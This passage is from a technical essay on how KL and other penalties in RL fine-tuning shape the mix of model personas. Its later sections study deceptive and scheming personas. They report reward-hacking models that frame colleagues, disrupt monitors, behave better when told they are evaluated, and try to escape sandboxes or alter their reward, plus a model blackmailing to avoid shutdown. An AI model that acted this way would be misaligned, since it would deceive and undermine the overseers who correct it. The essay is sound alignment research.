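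A forward KL penalty may not preserve many personas. Its gradient is estimated from the policy's own samples and is correct only on average. If a persona falls from 10% to one in a million, ρ for its responses is about 100,000, so the penalty acts to restore it only about once per million responses, in one very large update. Most runs would end before that. The penalty also compares next-token probabilities only after openings that the policy has written. It could protect the campaigner's first word, but not an argument the campaigner would have made after an opening the policy no longer uses.

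### Penalties between and beyond the two KLs

Forward and reverse KL are both f-divergences, which measure distance by averaging some function f of the ratio u = π(y)/π_ref(y) over the reference model. In 2023, Go, Korbak and colleagues introduced f-DPG, which fits language models to a chosen target using various f-divergences. The same year, Wang, Jiang and colleagues introduced f-DPO, which generalises DPO from reverse KL to other f-divergences. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the main motivation for f-DPO was that mode-seeking reverse KL can reduce diversity.

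With any such penalty, the optimal policy satisfies

$$f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)=\frac{r(y)-\Lambda}{\beta}$$

wherever its probability is positive. What happens to a low-scoring persona depends on how f′ behaves as the ratio approaches zero. For reverse KL, f′(u) is ln u plus a constant, which gives the exponential. For forward KL it is −1/u, which gives the much gentler fraction. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also has a logarithm in f′, so its optimum still shrinks weak personas exponentially. A chi-squared penalty, which researchers have proposed to prevent over-optimisation of the reward, has a finite f′ at zero and can remove a persona completely.

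This table gives the optimal shares of the teacher and the satirist, with the four penalties scaled so that small changes to the policy cost the same:

| Penalty | Teacher, β = 0.1 | Satirist, β = 0.1 | Satirist, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 7.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | 11.6% | 0.04% | 10⁻¹² |
| Jensen–Shannon | 12.7% | 0.24% | 10⁻⁷ |
| Forward KL | 13.7% | 0.86% | 0.19% |

The numbers partly support Li, Zhou and colleagues' argument that researchers have neglected other divergences. But swapping the divergence is only a limited remedy, since the analyst has at least 85% in every case. None of these penalties changes the odds between equally rewarded personas.

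Few tests have used real models. GX-Chen and colleagues also tried a forward KL penalty in the task where Qwen2.5-3B had to answer "1" or "2". They concluded that ordinary training fails to keep both answers, whether the penalty is forward or reverse KL.

### Separating variety from loyalty to the reference

Reverse KL equals the cross-entropy, H(π, π_ref), minus the policy's entropy, H(π). The cross-entropy is low when the policy generates text to which the reference model assigns high probability, and the entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. The penalty therefore subtracts β times the cross-entropy from the reward and adds β times the entropy. A small β weakens both the incentive for variety and the pull toward the reference.

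Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each part its own coefficient:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

Setting α = β gives the standard objective. A larger α makes the optimal policy less sensitive to reward gaps and flattens the reference probabilities. If the three personas each had a single stock answer, α = 0.1 with β = 0.02 would give the analyst 77%, the teacher 23% and the satirist 0.3%. Setting both coefficients to 0.02 would give the analyst 99.8%.

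The flattening also changes the odds between equally good answers, whereas the standard objective preserves them. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, a 2025 paper that applies the same separation to coding agents, gives a formula in which the less likely of two correct answers gets the larger boost when α is larger than β. If α is twice β, reference odds of 19 to 1 become about 4.4 to 1.

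At α = 1 the policy approaches proportional representation, in which it expresses each view as often as annotators prefer it. In the earlier ring road example, 60% of annotators favour the campaigner's view, but the reference model expresses it only 10% of the time. The standard objective at β = 1 raised that share to 14%. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and one stock answer per view, the share reaches 55%.

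The preference-matching penalty of Xiao and colleagues is the extreme case of this, with α = 1 and no cross-entropy term, which makes the optimal policy proportional to exp(r(y)). In principle this gives 60%, but in the experiments described earlier it only reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences.

A pure entropy bonus rewards variety of any kind, including garbled text, and garbled strings vastly outnumber sensible ones. Suppose the reference model writes garbled text 0.1% of the time, spread over a million times as many strings as its fluent text. At α = 2β, and with equal rewards, garbled text would make up 97% of the optimal policy's output. If α is 0.1, a reward model would have to score garbled text about 0.35 lower than fluent text for the two to be equally common. For the same reason, Xiao and colleagues needed a variant of their method that applies only to responses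 resembling natural language.

Slocum and colleagues found that quality starts to fall when α is much larger than β, but more slowly than when they raised the sampling temperature, the usual way of getting more varied text. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public preference dataset, using a version of their objective that works like DPO, and asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The model trained with ordinary DPO repeatedly named the doctor Amelia. At a sampling temperature of 1.4 the stories varied more, but one turned into fragments of code and non-words. With α = 2β the names and relationships varied and the text stayed mostly readable.

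Temperature flattens each token's probabilities separately, so one unlikely token can derail the rest of a response, whereas the entropy coefficient flattens the probabilities of whole responses and preserves their ranking.

The best results came from values of α between β and 1, short of proportional representation. One reason may be noise in the ratings. Annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is thought to be random error. If so, favouring the majority corrects mistakes that a policy would reproduce if it matched the annotators' split.

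### Levelling the good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward instead of the penalty. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), starts with a threshold τ for what counts as a good response. In each batch it picks an anchor z, the good response that the reference model finds most likely, and replaces the reward of every good response y with

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).$$

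Responses below the threshold keep their original reward. The adjustment exactly offsets a good response's low reference probability, so under a reverse KL penalty the optimal policy gives all good responses the same probability. With τ = 0.9, β = 0.1 and one stock answer per persona, the analyst and the teacher would each get almost exactly 50%, and the satirist would get 0.02%.

For good responses, subtracting the reverse KL penalty from MARA's adjusted reward leaves a constant minus β ln π(y), which acts as an entropy bonus with no pull toward the reference. The full penalty still applies to bad responses. This avoids much of the trouble with gibberish, provided that the reward model scores gibberish below the threshold.

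In the "1" or "2" task, many MARA runs learned to give the two numbers about equally often. In a harder test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' prompts using one reward model, then evaluated it on separate creative prompts using another. They added MARA to RLOO, a standard RL algorithm.

| Training | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
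|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The last column counts functionally different answers, with a standard error of about 0.25. The forward version's lead over RLOO, 0.74, is about twice the standard error of the difference, while the reverse version's lead is easily small enough to be noise. Neither version produced clearly more variety of meaning than ordinary training, and all four trained models scored below the untrained one. The test rewards suggest that MARA did not reduce quality. The project page's claim that MARA "improves diversity with no loss in quality" fits the number task better than this one.

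MARA also equalizes probability across responses rather than personas. If the engineer has 100 good answers about the ring road and the campaigner has 10, the ideal policy writes as the engineer ten times as often. The method can't correct for this because it has no information about which responses come from the same persona. GX-Chen and colleagues consider it an advantage that MARA needs no external measure of diversity, and this does make the method easy to use.

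Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are trained to sample each output in proportion to its reward. FlowRL, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, draws on them. It turns the rewards into a target distribution, using a learned estimate of the normalising constant, and reduces the reverse KL from the policy to that target. The standard objective does this implicitly, with its own optimal policy as the target. With the same target, FlowRL would have the same optimal policy, so any extra variety would have to come from a flatter target or from training that gets closer to the optimum.

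### Setting the mix of viewpoints directly

All of these methods control personas indirectly, through the probabilities of individual responses. Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer write down the desired mix, q, which states how often each perspective should appear on prompts where several are reasonable. Let p(s) be the share of the policy's responses that express perspective s. They add a second penalty to J, and with its strength written as κ the objective becomes

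$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

They prove that the new penalty changes only how often each perspective appears. Within a perspective, the responses keep the same relative probabilities as in the standard optimal policy. If p₀(s) is a perspective's share in that policy, its new share is

$$p^*(s)\;\propto\;p_0(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\kappa)}\;q(s)^{\kappa/(\beta+\kappa)} .$$

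Suppose a developer wants the analyst, teacher and satirist to write 50%, 30% and 20% of responses, and β is 0.02.

| | No second penalty | κ = 0.02 | κ = 0.2 | κ = 1 | Target q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 99.8% | 96.3% | 71.5% | 56.3% | 50% |
| Teacher | 0.24% | 3.7% | 26.0% | 30.3% | 30% |
| Satirist | 10⁻¹² | 0.00006% | 2.5% | 13.3% | 20% |

A weak second penalty does little for the satirist, but at κ = 0.2 it raises the satirist's share from one in a trillion to one in 40. This protection lasts even if the developer removes the original penalty. As β falls to zero with κ fixed, each share approaches a value proportional to q(s) exp(M(s)/κ), where M(s) is the highest reward any response with that perspective can earn. At κ = 0.2, the satirist's share would still be 2.4%.

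The method needs a way to measure p. In stance-distribution matching, the version that Dierking and colleagues implemented, one language model classifies prompts as relevant or irrelevant to the chosen value, and another rates where each response falls between the value's two poles. Measuring the mix separately for each prompt would take many samples, so the method pools the ratings across all relevant prompts.

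Pooling makes the requirement much looser. A model could meet a 50/50 target on individualism by always giving the individualist answer about holidays and the collectivist answer about money. The researchers argue that overall proportions matter more to users than variation between repeated answers to one request. That's reasonable for everyday advice, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to hear both the engineer and the campaigner on the ring road.

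The evidence so far is preliminary. In two settings with an 8B Llama 3 model, the researchers rewarded one pole of one value and set a target mix for another. The model's default moved to the rewarded pole on the first value, and its mix on the second moved closer to the target. They have not tested whether the method also preserves steerability.

### Unwanted personas and the choice of target

A method that protects every persona in the reference model also protects the ones that developers trained the model to drop. Suppose we add a persona to the earlier three that has a prior weight of 0.1%, gives dangerous medical advice and always earns a reward of 0. At β = 0.02, the forward penalty leaves this persona with about one response in 50,000, so a service that answers a million medical questions a day would give dangerous advice about 20 times. The steep exponential that removes the satirist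 is useful here, because under the reverse penalty it would cut this persona's share to around 10⁻²⁵.

A general entropy bonus has the same weakness, because only the reward separates a minority opinion from a bad answer. MARA handles this case better, since dangerous advice falls below the threshold if the reward model detects it. But a reward model fitted to a divided group of annotators also scores minority opinions lower, and a threshold set too high would exclude those too. Stance-distribution matching can set an unwanted perspective's target to zero, but only if someone has named that perspective and the judging model can detect it.

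Each method also requires someone to decide what the right mix is. Preference matching uses the annotators' split, which may reflect who the developer hired. A forward penalty uses the reference model's mix, which for OLMo 3's Think model would mean the narrow range left by two teacher models. Stance-distribution matching requires explicit percentages, and it's not clear where these should come from. A national opinion poll about the ring road would give a different answer from a poll of the people living beside it. Opinion polls may not be appropriate at all for questions with a strong expert consensus. Dierking and colleagues treat this as a normative problem separate from their technical one, and leave the choice of targets to future work.

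Developers who use the standard objective also choose a target mix of personas, through the reference weights, the reward and β, but they rarely work out the percentages.

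## Whether the penalty holds back rare deceptive personas

A persona that gives dangerous medical advice is easy to penalise because its answers are visibly bad, but one that hides its aims would give good answers throughout training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "scheming" for an AI that performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. In one common version, the AI behaves well so that training doesn't change its goals, then pursues those goals once it has more freedom.

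The KL penalty seems to offer some protection against deceptive personas. Very little pretraining text comes from an author who feigns cooperation through a long training process, so a scheming persona should have a tiny prior weight w. Adopting that persona fully produces a KL divergence of about −ln w nats. For a one-in-a-million persona at β = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.69 units of reward. An honest assistant persona with a large prior weight could earn the same reward with almost no penalty.

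This argument assumes that the weight is tiny on the prompts that matter, but weights depend on the prompt, and pretraining data contain plenty of stories about treacherous machines. Palat's *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?* describes a simulated test in which a fictional company was about to shut down Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of the relevant scenarios. Anthropic now believes that the behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and that its post-training at the time made the behaviour neither worse nor better. This is the company's own diagnosis, and blackmail under threat of shutdown is much cruder than scheming. Still, the case suggests that a bad AI character can be rare in ordinary conversation but common in certain settings.

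### A long task can outweigh the penalty

Even if the persona's prior weight really is tiny, the KL penalty for adopting it applies only once per response. For a prior weight of 0.1%, the penalty is 6.9 nats, or 0.35 units of reward at β = 0.05. It is the same for a one-line sum as for a programming job with 200 steps, but the effect of a difference in skill multiplies with every step.

Suppose that a deceptive persona has a prior weight of 0.1% and gets 99% of steps right, while an ordinary persona has the remaining 99.9% and gets 95% right. A program awards 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. These rates are invented, and nothing shows that deceptive personas are more competent than honest ones. The pass/fail formula from Oh and colleagues then gives the following shares under the optimal policy:

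| Steps in the task | Ordinary persona passes | Deceptive persona passes | Deceptive share at β = 0.2 | Deceptive share at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 61% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.59% | 37% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 13% | 2.0% | 79% |

On the 200-step task, the ordinary persona passes about once in 28,500 attempts and the deceptive one about once in 7.5. The deceptive persona accounts for only one in a thousand of the reference model's responses, but 79% of those that pass. At β = 0.05, nearly all of the optimal policy's responses pass.

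In this example, a penalty four times as strong (β = 0.2) keeps the deceptive persona at 2%, but it also stops the model from learning the task. Passing responses of any kind make up only 0.017% of what the reference model writes, so a policy that always passed would have a KL of 8.7 nats. The penalty on that policy would be 1.7, more than the reward of 1 for a pass, and the optimal policy still fails about 98% of the time. If a pass earned a reward of 10 instead, β would have to be ten times larger to have the same effect.

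A real run would probably not reach this optimum directly. The reference model passes the 200-step task about once in 5,900 attempts, so most batches would contain no success to reinforce. Developers usually address this by starting with easier tasks or giving partial credit. On a short task, the deceptive persona gains very little, though small gains can compound across prompts through shared parameters.

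The example's bigger weakness is that it assumes the gap in skill between the two personas persists. Personas share most of the network, so training that teaches one of them to write correct code probably teaches the other. If both reached 99% per step, their odds would stay at 999 to 1 for a task of any length. Plotting could also distract the deceptive persona and make it the less accurate one. If it got 94% of steps right against the ordinary persona's 95%, its share after 200 steps would fall to about 0.012%.

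Carlsmith considers a similar argument one of the better reasons to worry less about scheming. A schemer has to work out why good performance serves its long-term goal and keep checking for chances to defect. This extra work may lower its reward. Carlsmith suggests developers could deliberately increase this disadvantage, for example by putting models under more time pressure.

### Personas that behave alike in training

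Now suppose that the deceptive persona is exactly as skilled as an honest one and writes the same responses, with the same probabilities, on every training prompt. Let a and b be the shares of the honest persona h and the scheming persona s, and write the policy as

$$\pi(y\mid x)=a\,\pi_h(y\mid x)+b\,\pi_s(y\mid x)+\text{other personas}.$$

If π_h and π_s are equal on the training prompts, the first two terms add up to (a + b) π_h(y | x). The reward and the penalty depend only on the probabilities of responses, so changing how a + b is split between a and b doesn't affect them. A network that is 99.9% honest persona and 0.1% scheming persona therefore gets the same J as one that is half of each.

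At any β, the KL penalty exerts no pull toward the original odds between two personas that give the same responses, although it does pull weakly toward the original odds between two different answers that earn the same reward. Replacing reverse KL with forward KL or any other f-divergence changes nothing, because all of them compare the same output probabilities. Matching a target mix of viewpoints doesn't help either, since the judging model would rate both personas' responses identically.

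The personas would differ only on prompts outside training, such as one that offers a real chance to disable a monitor. Developers can try to include such prompts in training, but a competent schemer would behave well whenever it suspected a test. Carlsmith therefore suggests making real opportunities hard to tell apart from tests.

His argument also covers schemers that no pretrained persona resembles. If performing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of long-term goals would motivate a model to do so, whereas the honest goals that lead to good performance are much more specific. Training could produce one of those long-term goals by accident and reinforce it. Or, once a model understands its own training, turning it into a schemer might be the easiest way to improve its performance. He estimated about a 25% chance that a goal-directed, situationally aware model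 of somewhat better than human ability would be scheming to a substantial extent, given ordinary pretraining and RLHF on long real-world tasks. A low prior weight isn't evidence against a goal that training produces, and if the new goal leaves the responses unchanged, acquiring it doesn't increase the KL.

But Carlsmith also doubts that scheming would work. The model's goals might keep changing even while it performed well to protect them, and the model might never gain enough power to make the effort worthwhile. Before a model understands its situation, training also penalises a schemer-like goal whenever that goal leads the model to sacrifice reward. None of these reasons to doubt that schemers would be common depends on the KL penalty.

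The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, describes the same ambiguity without personas. It concerns which "cognitive patterns" inside a model cause actions in training that preserve the patterns' own influence in deployment. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, describes three candidates. Fitness-seekers want reward or continued influence for its own sake. Schemers want influence as a means to another long-term goal. Kludges are bundles of narrower drives that happened to score well, such as flattering the user or hard-coding test cases. If one way of behaving earns the most reward, the best-adapted pattern of each kind behaves that way during training, even if that means exploiting flaws in the reward.

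The three could act very differently in deployment. A schemer might sabotage oversight, while a kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently. The post concedes that the model leaves out reflection and that reflection may be the main source of AI motivations. This is a large omission for a theory of scheming, because a schemer has to reason its way to good behaviour.

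If the reasoning appears in the response, the two personas no longer write the same text. The reference model rarely writes out a plan to look cooperative until deployment, so the penalty would apply to a reasoning model that did. But the policy can avoid the penalty by leaving out the plan and keeping the behaviour.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found a hint of this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained Olmo 3 models on programming tasks whose tests the models could cheat. In two runs of the 7B model with similar rates of cheating, the model trained with the penalty (β = 0.02) was substantially more likely than the one trained without it (β = 0) to reason about an honest solution and then cheat anyway. A similar comparison with the 32B model found a difference in the same direction. A penalty on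 unlikely text could produce this pattern, but Golechha and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it did, because they haven't repeated the comparison with more random seeds.

### When the reward favours bad behaviour

Even if a deceptive persona has neither greater skill nor a perfect disguise, RL can strengthen it by rewarding its bad behavior. In reward hacking, for example, a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task. If cheating is more typical of dishonest personas than honest ones, reinforcing it should raise the dishonest personas' weights, by the same logic as emergent misalignment from insecure code.

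Anthropic tested this in a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through extra training on synthetic documents, then trained it with RL on programming environments from Anthropic's production training. Models that learned to hack also behaved badly in tests unrelated to the programming tasks.

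Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and tools, which makes it possible to see how much depended on Anthropic's setup. Their programming tasks allowed three hacks, among them ending the program with a success code before any test could fail. In the prompted version, the instructions described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In the other version, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic articles, blog posts and papers about the hacks, and the RL prompts didn't mention them. Afterwards a strict judge, Claude Opus 4.6, counted clearly malicious answers on several tests. The table gives the results for some of the models that learned to hack:

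| Model | Learned of the hacks from | β | Average misalignment | Frames a colleague | Disrupts a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first seed | Documents | 0 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | Documents | 0 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first seed | Documents | 0 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second seed | Documents | 0 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 0 | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
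| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 0.02 | 4.3% | 18% | 2% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 0 | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 0 | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |

The reproduction found reliable hacking but inconsistent misalignment. In the models trained on documents, most of the increase in misalignment came from a single test, on framing a colleague. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models in the same way with the hacks disabled, and the 7B control drifted somewhat toward misalignment too, so the 7B result is less clear than its 65% suggests. Training the 32B model on the documents raised misalignment before any RL, so RL did not cause all of the misalignment. Anthropic had found no such effect from training on the documents.

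The KL penalty gave little protection. In the prompted version, all four models learned to hack at most of the penalty strengths tried, which ranged from β = 0 to 0.02, and the two prompted 7B runs in the table ended with almost the same misalignment. In a wider set of 32B runs, with β up to 0.1, stronger penalties made hacking slower and less consistent. The penalty didn't do more because it was small relative to the reward. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, while at β = 0.02 a hack with a prior probability of one in a million would incur a penalty of only 0.28 (before any rescaling of the rewards by the training algorithm).

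Golechha and colleagues found that a 32B model that had learned to hack misbehaved less when they added a phrase to the prompt saying that it was being evaluated. This reduced misbehavior more than telling the model to act aligned did. The result hints at deception, because a schemer would behave this way, but the differences and samples were small, and the researchers say they aren't confident in them.

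OpenAI found a similar pattern in a stronger reasoning model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a version of o3-mini that learned to cheat on unit tests during RL with a baseline that almost never tried to cheat. As training went on, deception about tool use and sabotage of oversight became more common in the cheating model and less common in the baseline. Whether RL produced the bad behaviour therefore depended on what was rewarded.

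Flawed rewards also occur in production training. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), Anthropic reviewed its production RL environments in April 2026 and found problems such as hackable rewards or broken tasks in more than 10% of them. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew or judged to be hackable. In simulations, the model tried to escape its sandbox, attack outside infrastructure and alter its own reward function. Before this training, the model did not behave comparably.

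Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that the misbehavior depended on the prompt. The trained model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, was no worse than the regular one with ordinary users, and refused when they asked for help with a terrorist plot or urged it to escape. But it complied when Anthropic told it that the task would be graded and made the grader visible in its environment. In terms of the mixture, training had raised a cheating persona's weight on prompts that look like graded tasks and left it low elsewhere.

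### Selecting a persona or distorting it

Researchers disagree about whether RL raises and lowers the weights of existing personas. In support of the idea, Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly rewards behaviour a human-like character could show, and that adjusting a character the model can already simulate is a smaller change than building a new agent. They also cite a comparison of models before and after post-training in which fewer than 1% of the internal features were new.

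They don't claim that pretrained characters explain everything, and one of their own experiments is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of that view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text, in the user's turn, in which a coin flip decided between a task the Assistant likes and one it dislikes. The model continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The base model showed no such bias, so something in the post-trained model was favouring the Assistant's preferences even where the Assistant wasn't speaking.

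Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects heavy RL to matter much more. In the scenario, training first gives the model the identity of a helpful and honest assistant, and further training on long tasks then distorts that identity. For instance, the model's idea of honesty comes to allow convenient phrasing, and habits such as acquiring resources, at first a means of being helpful, become goals in themselves. Kokotajlo thinks the same Assistant persists throughout, rather than a second, alien agent taking over, but that it changes so much that calling it a persona becomes misleading. Marks compared this to mammalian forelimbs, which share an ancestral structure but have become very different from it. Marks also acknowledged that either a persona or something else could produce power-seeking and gaming of evaluations, so observing them wouldn't settle the question.

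The KL penalty matters to this dispute because it favours selecting an existing persona over distorting the policy into something new. Switching to a pretrained persona with prior weight w adds −ln w to the KL once. Writing as no pretrained persona would keeps adding to the KL throughout the response, because each token is on average slightly less likely under the reference model than under the policy. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, a 10,000-token response has a KL of 100 nats, which is a penalty of 5 units of reward at β = 0.05. However, many recipes for RL with checkable rewards now omit the penalty, and those are the long, intensive runs that Kokotajlo is worried about.

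Critics also object that the persona selection model explains results only after the fact. One critic argued that if training on insecure code had not made models malicious, its supporters could have claimed that result as a success too, because most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. Marks replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. By his estimate, about a sixth of them insert a command that opens a file to every user, for no reason related to the request. He added that the account predicts only that this training makes models more malicious, and that broadly malicious answers remain quite rare.

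The reply plausibly explains the direction of the effect but not its size. Suppose that 1% of programmers are malicious, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a careless one to write a given insecure example. After three independent examples, the odds of malice would be 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. Thousands of examples should then make the model almost always malicious, but they don't. Because the theory is compatible with anything from a slight increase in malice to near certainty, it is hard to refute.

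Newer results are a harder test of the persona selection model, which predicts that explicit permission to cheat should prevent wider misalignment, as an explicit request for insecure code did. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the system prompt on the 7B model, and permissive prompts produced the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor, although the results were noisy. Hacker Opus fits the account if one adds a separate character for graded tasks, but nobody seems to have predicted that the misbehaviour would be confined to those tasks.

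### Raising the weight of a good persona

If reward and penalty can't separate an honest persona from one that imitates it, the balance between the two before RL matters more. Several groups have therefore tried to change the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text improved the finished assistant's behavior, while adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs worsened it.

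Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, go further and write the desired persona into the data. They took 51.4 million pretraining documents, about 10% of the total, split evenly by token count between harmful and benign text. Another model inserted a first-person reflection into each document, judging the preceding text by a written constitution. The reflections average 53 tokens and follow a special assistant marker. After pretraining, they fine-tuned on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answers in the same reflective voice. They call this step persona binding because it attaches the pretrained persona to the assistant's role.

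To test whether timing matters, they compared models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining with models trained on the same reflections only at the end. One test used two-choice moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, including the reflections throughout lowered the rate of risky choices by about 4 percentage points more than adding them at the end. In a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the difference was 19 points. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), however, reflections at the end of pretraining were enough.

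The benefit on the dilemmas depended on fine-tuning data that matched the pretrained persona, and the model kept much less of it when fine-tuned on the original answers to the same prompts. Minder and colleagues also removed every fine-tuning example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while an ordinary model never did, so some of the assistant's behaviour came directly from pretraining.

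Making the honest persona more likely in the prior would reduce the deceptive persona's share, but a consistent reward for deception can overcome this. In the 200-step example, making the honest persona ten times as likely relative to the deceptive one would cut the deceptive share from 79% to 28%. However, the deceptive persona's advantage grows by about 4% per step, so the share would return to 79% if the task were 56 steps longer. A better prior should help more when the two personas earn the same reward, though even then the objective does nothing to preserve the honest persona's initial advantage.

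The study doesn't test any of this directly. Its models are too small for realistic tests of strategic deception, and it measured their choices from the probabilities of the two options rather than from their actions. Post-training was supervised fine-tuning, without RL or a KL penalty. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models further on 60,000 chemistry examples, the early-exposure models kept their lead on values, but all models got worse, and the success rate of one simple jailbreak rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples restored most of what was lost. Whether the binding survives RL remains an open problem, and Minder and colleagues note that some developers already use about as much computing power for RL as for pretraining.
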